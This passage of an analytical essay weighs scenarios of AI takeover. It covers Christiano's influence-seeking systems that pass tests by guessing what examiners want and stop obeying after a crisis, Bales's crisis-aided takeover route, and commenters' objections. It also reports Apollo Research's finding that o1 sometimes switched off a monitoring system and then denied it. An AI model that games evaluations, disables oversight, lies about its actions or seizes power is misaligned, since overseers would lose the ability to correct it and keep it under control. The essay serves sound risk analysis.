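Bales's third route is an AI takeover made easier by the crisis. If a few people already hold most of the power, the AI systems that act for them start with a great deal of it and have fewer opponents to defeat to gain the rest. Bales mentions a theory that the Spanish found it easier to conquer parts of South America, where power was concentrated, than North America, where it wasn't. A society in crisis is also less likely to recognise the danger and agree on a response. A system could therefore succeed with less ability than it would need in normal times, and because the attempt would be less risky, a system with only a moderate desire for power might try.

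Christiano's second scenario explains how such systems might come into widespread use. Training favours whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence has reason to score well because doing so gets it more responsibility. Tests for good behaviour could make such systems more common. Suppose that 1% of candidate systems seek influence, and that they pass each test 99% of the time because they work out what the examiners want. Honest systems make ordinary mistakes and pass 90% of the time. If developers keep only the systems that pass and copy them to replace the others, influence-seekers make up about 2.6% after ten rounds and 54% after fifty. These figures are invented, and Christiano says he doesn't know how common such systems would be.

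He then describes how a crisis could turn them against people:

1. Influence-seeking systems make themselves useful, because that is the best way to gain influence.
2. Some misbehave, and people fix the small failures. They may therefore never get a medium-sized warning.
3. Society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together.
4. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack puts some systems in conditions for which nobody trained them. They fail, and the disruption makes others fail.
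5. Influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from securing power after the catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate, so they stop obeying.

This makes it harder to distinguish an error from an adversary. The first failures might be as unintentional as the faulty scan reader's, and people might respond as they would to any accident. But some of the systems they relied on would then start to act like adversaries, hiding, resisting and choosing when to act. Christiano says the immediate damage might look much like an ordinary breakdown. The difference is that people would afterwards be left with powerful systems that they probably couldn't remove.

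Christiano's scenario also addresses a weakness in the case for permanent loss, because an accident does the damage and influence-seeking systems then prevent the recovery. After an accident that destroys much of a society's repair capacity, outsiders can usually help restore it. An adversary could stop them, but would struggle to cause that much damage on its own.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted in the comments that this would happen. He argued that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. He added that the world's leaders could do enormous harm if they all launched coups at once, but that this doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. The computer scientist Wei Dai replied that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much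 coordination.

Ngo later lowered his confidence in the scenario because it doesn't distinguish a recoverable shock from an unrecoverable one. He asked whether AI would need to control armies, or only basic infrastructure, and how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from shutting them down one at a time. Without answers to these questions, the scenario explains how an accident might become permanent but gives little help in estimating how likely that is.

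### Repair or complete loss

Carl Shulman, who also commented on Christiano's post, thinks that halfway failures are unstable. If people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will immediately use it to make better-aligned AI, and then to undo much of the damage. If they have lost the power to reverse the damage, they will keep losing control over the future until they have almost none. He therefore expects society to end up near one extreme or the other, rather than spend centuries in Christiano's first scenario.

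*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that gradual loss of control would take years, during which millions of very fast AI systems could work on alignment. These systems would either be honest enough to make progress, with each improvement helping with the next, or misaligned enough to sabotage the work or do it badly.

A commenter on Christiano's post warned that partly aligned AI might aim at the wrong thing when asked to improve alignment, just as it did in its other work. People could guard against this if they could check its solutions, but then supervising it would have been fairly easy from the start. Shulman's argument therefore works best where people need help finding a solution but can recognise a good one, and is weaker where the solution is too complicated for them to judge.

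Shulman's view only partly supports the sceptic. It suggests that people will repair most failures that leave them in control, but that the remaining failures will be complete. It doesn't give the probability of either outcome. Much would depend on whether AI that could help with repairs arrived while people could still act on its advice.

He allows for one lasting mixture of AI-run and human-run states. For example, AI systems might take over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own AI systems, and both kinds of state might survive. Humanity would have lost much, but not all, of its future, and the human-run states might or might not be able to recover what was lost.

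Christiano also told Shulman that the first scenario could be brief. He expected a robot takeover to follow, perhaps after about a year, because AI would be improving quickly by then. If he is right, gradual loss of control might be only the last period in which people could still prevent a takeover.

### Whether weaker systems would be enough

The three routes require different AI capabilities. The first doesn't need the best AI of the day, because rulers could use fairly ordinary systems to watch people and control drones. But it does need AI good enough to replace most of the soldiers and officials who might disobey.

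The second route needs AI that can do most work better or more cheaply than people. Such AI would be at the frontier when first built, but newer models would probably have overtaken it by the time it had spread through the whole economy. Most of the systems that displaced people could therefore be non-frontier.

The third route is hardest for weaker systems. Donald Hobson, another commenter, argued that a system that learns by trial and error usually has to misbehave before it finds out what it can get away with. An AI that runs a city's traffic lights might cause several crashes before it learned to cause only those that people would blame on someone else. People would probably switch it off or change it before it got that far. Systems like this could do serious harm, but they would struggle to hide a plan or to defend themselves against people with better AI.

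Christiano's scenario requires influence-seekers that can outthink whoever is checking them. A weaker system might manage this if the checkers were tired, poorly equipped or in the middle of a disaster. Open-weight models are also now only months behind the best closed ones, so a non-frontier model in 2028 may be far more capable than any public model today. Better AI would help the checkers too, provided it was trustworthy and they used it.

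Weaker systems could also cause a crisis that a more capable one exploits. For example, a shared fault in ordinary software might disable power and communications, and an influence-seeking system elsewhere might then take advantage. This seems the most plausible way for a broad failure to become permanent through AI takeover. But it requires a highly capable system, so it doesn't show that weak systems could cause a permanent failure by themselves.

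### Signs of resistance to oversight

AI systems have interfered with oversight in tests, though this doesn't show that they could keep control of anything important. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's o1 model sometimes tried to switch off a monitoring system that stood in the way of its assigned goal. It usually denied this when questioned afterwards. The researchers had told it to achieve the goal at all costs, so the tests are better evidence of what such a model can do than of what it would normally do.

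These results count against the sceptic's first premise, that a mere error doesn't attack the means of correcting it. An agent may damage oversight while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it, even if it doesn't want power for its own sake. The false denials bear more on the second premise, that errors are easy to see, although the researchers were watching and could see what the model had done. Tests like these can't show how often agents in ordinary use do this without being caught, or whether any could resist a serious attempt to shut them down.

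Christiano also estimated the risk of a takeover at 22% in a 2023 post, *My views on “doom”*. In 2019 he had said his median outcome was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. The two statements are compatible, since a 22% risk is very serious but still means a takeover is less likely than not.

Christiano's estimate deserves weight because he helped develop the training methods he worries about, but it is one expert's judgement. It also concerns AI that could take over. The third route's sceptics have much less capable AI in mind when they say that people would catch and correct ordinary systems.
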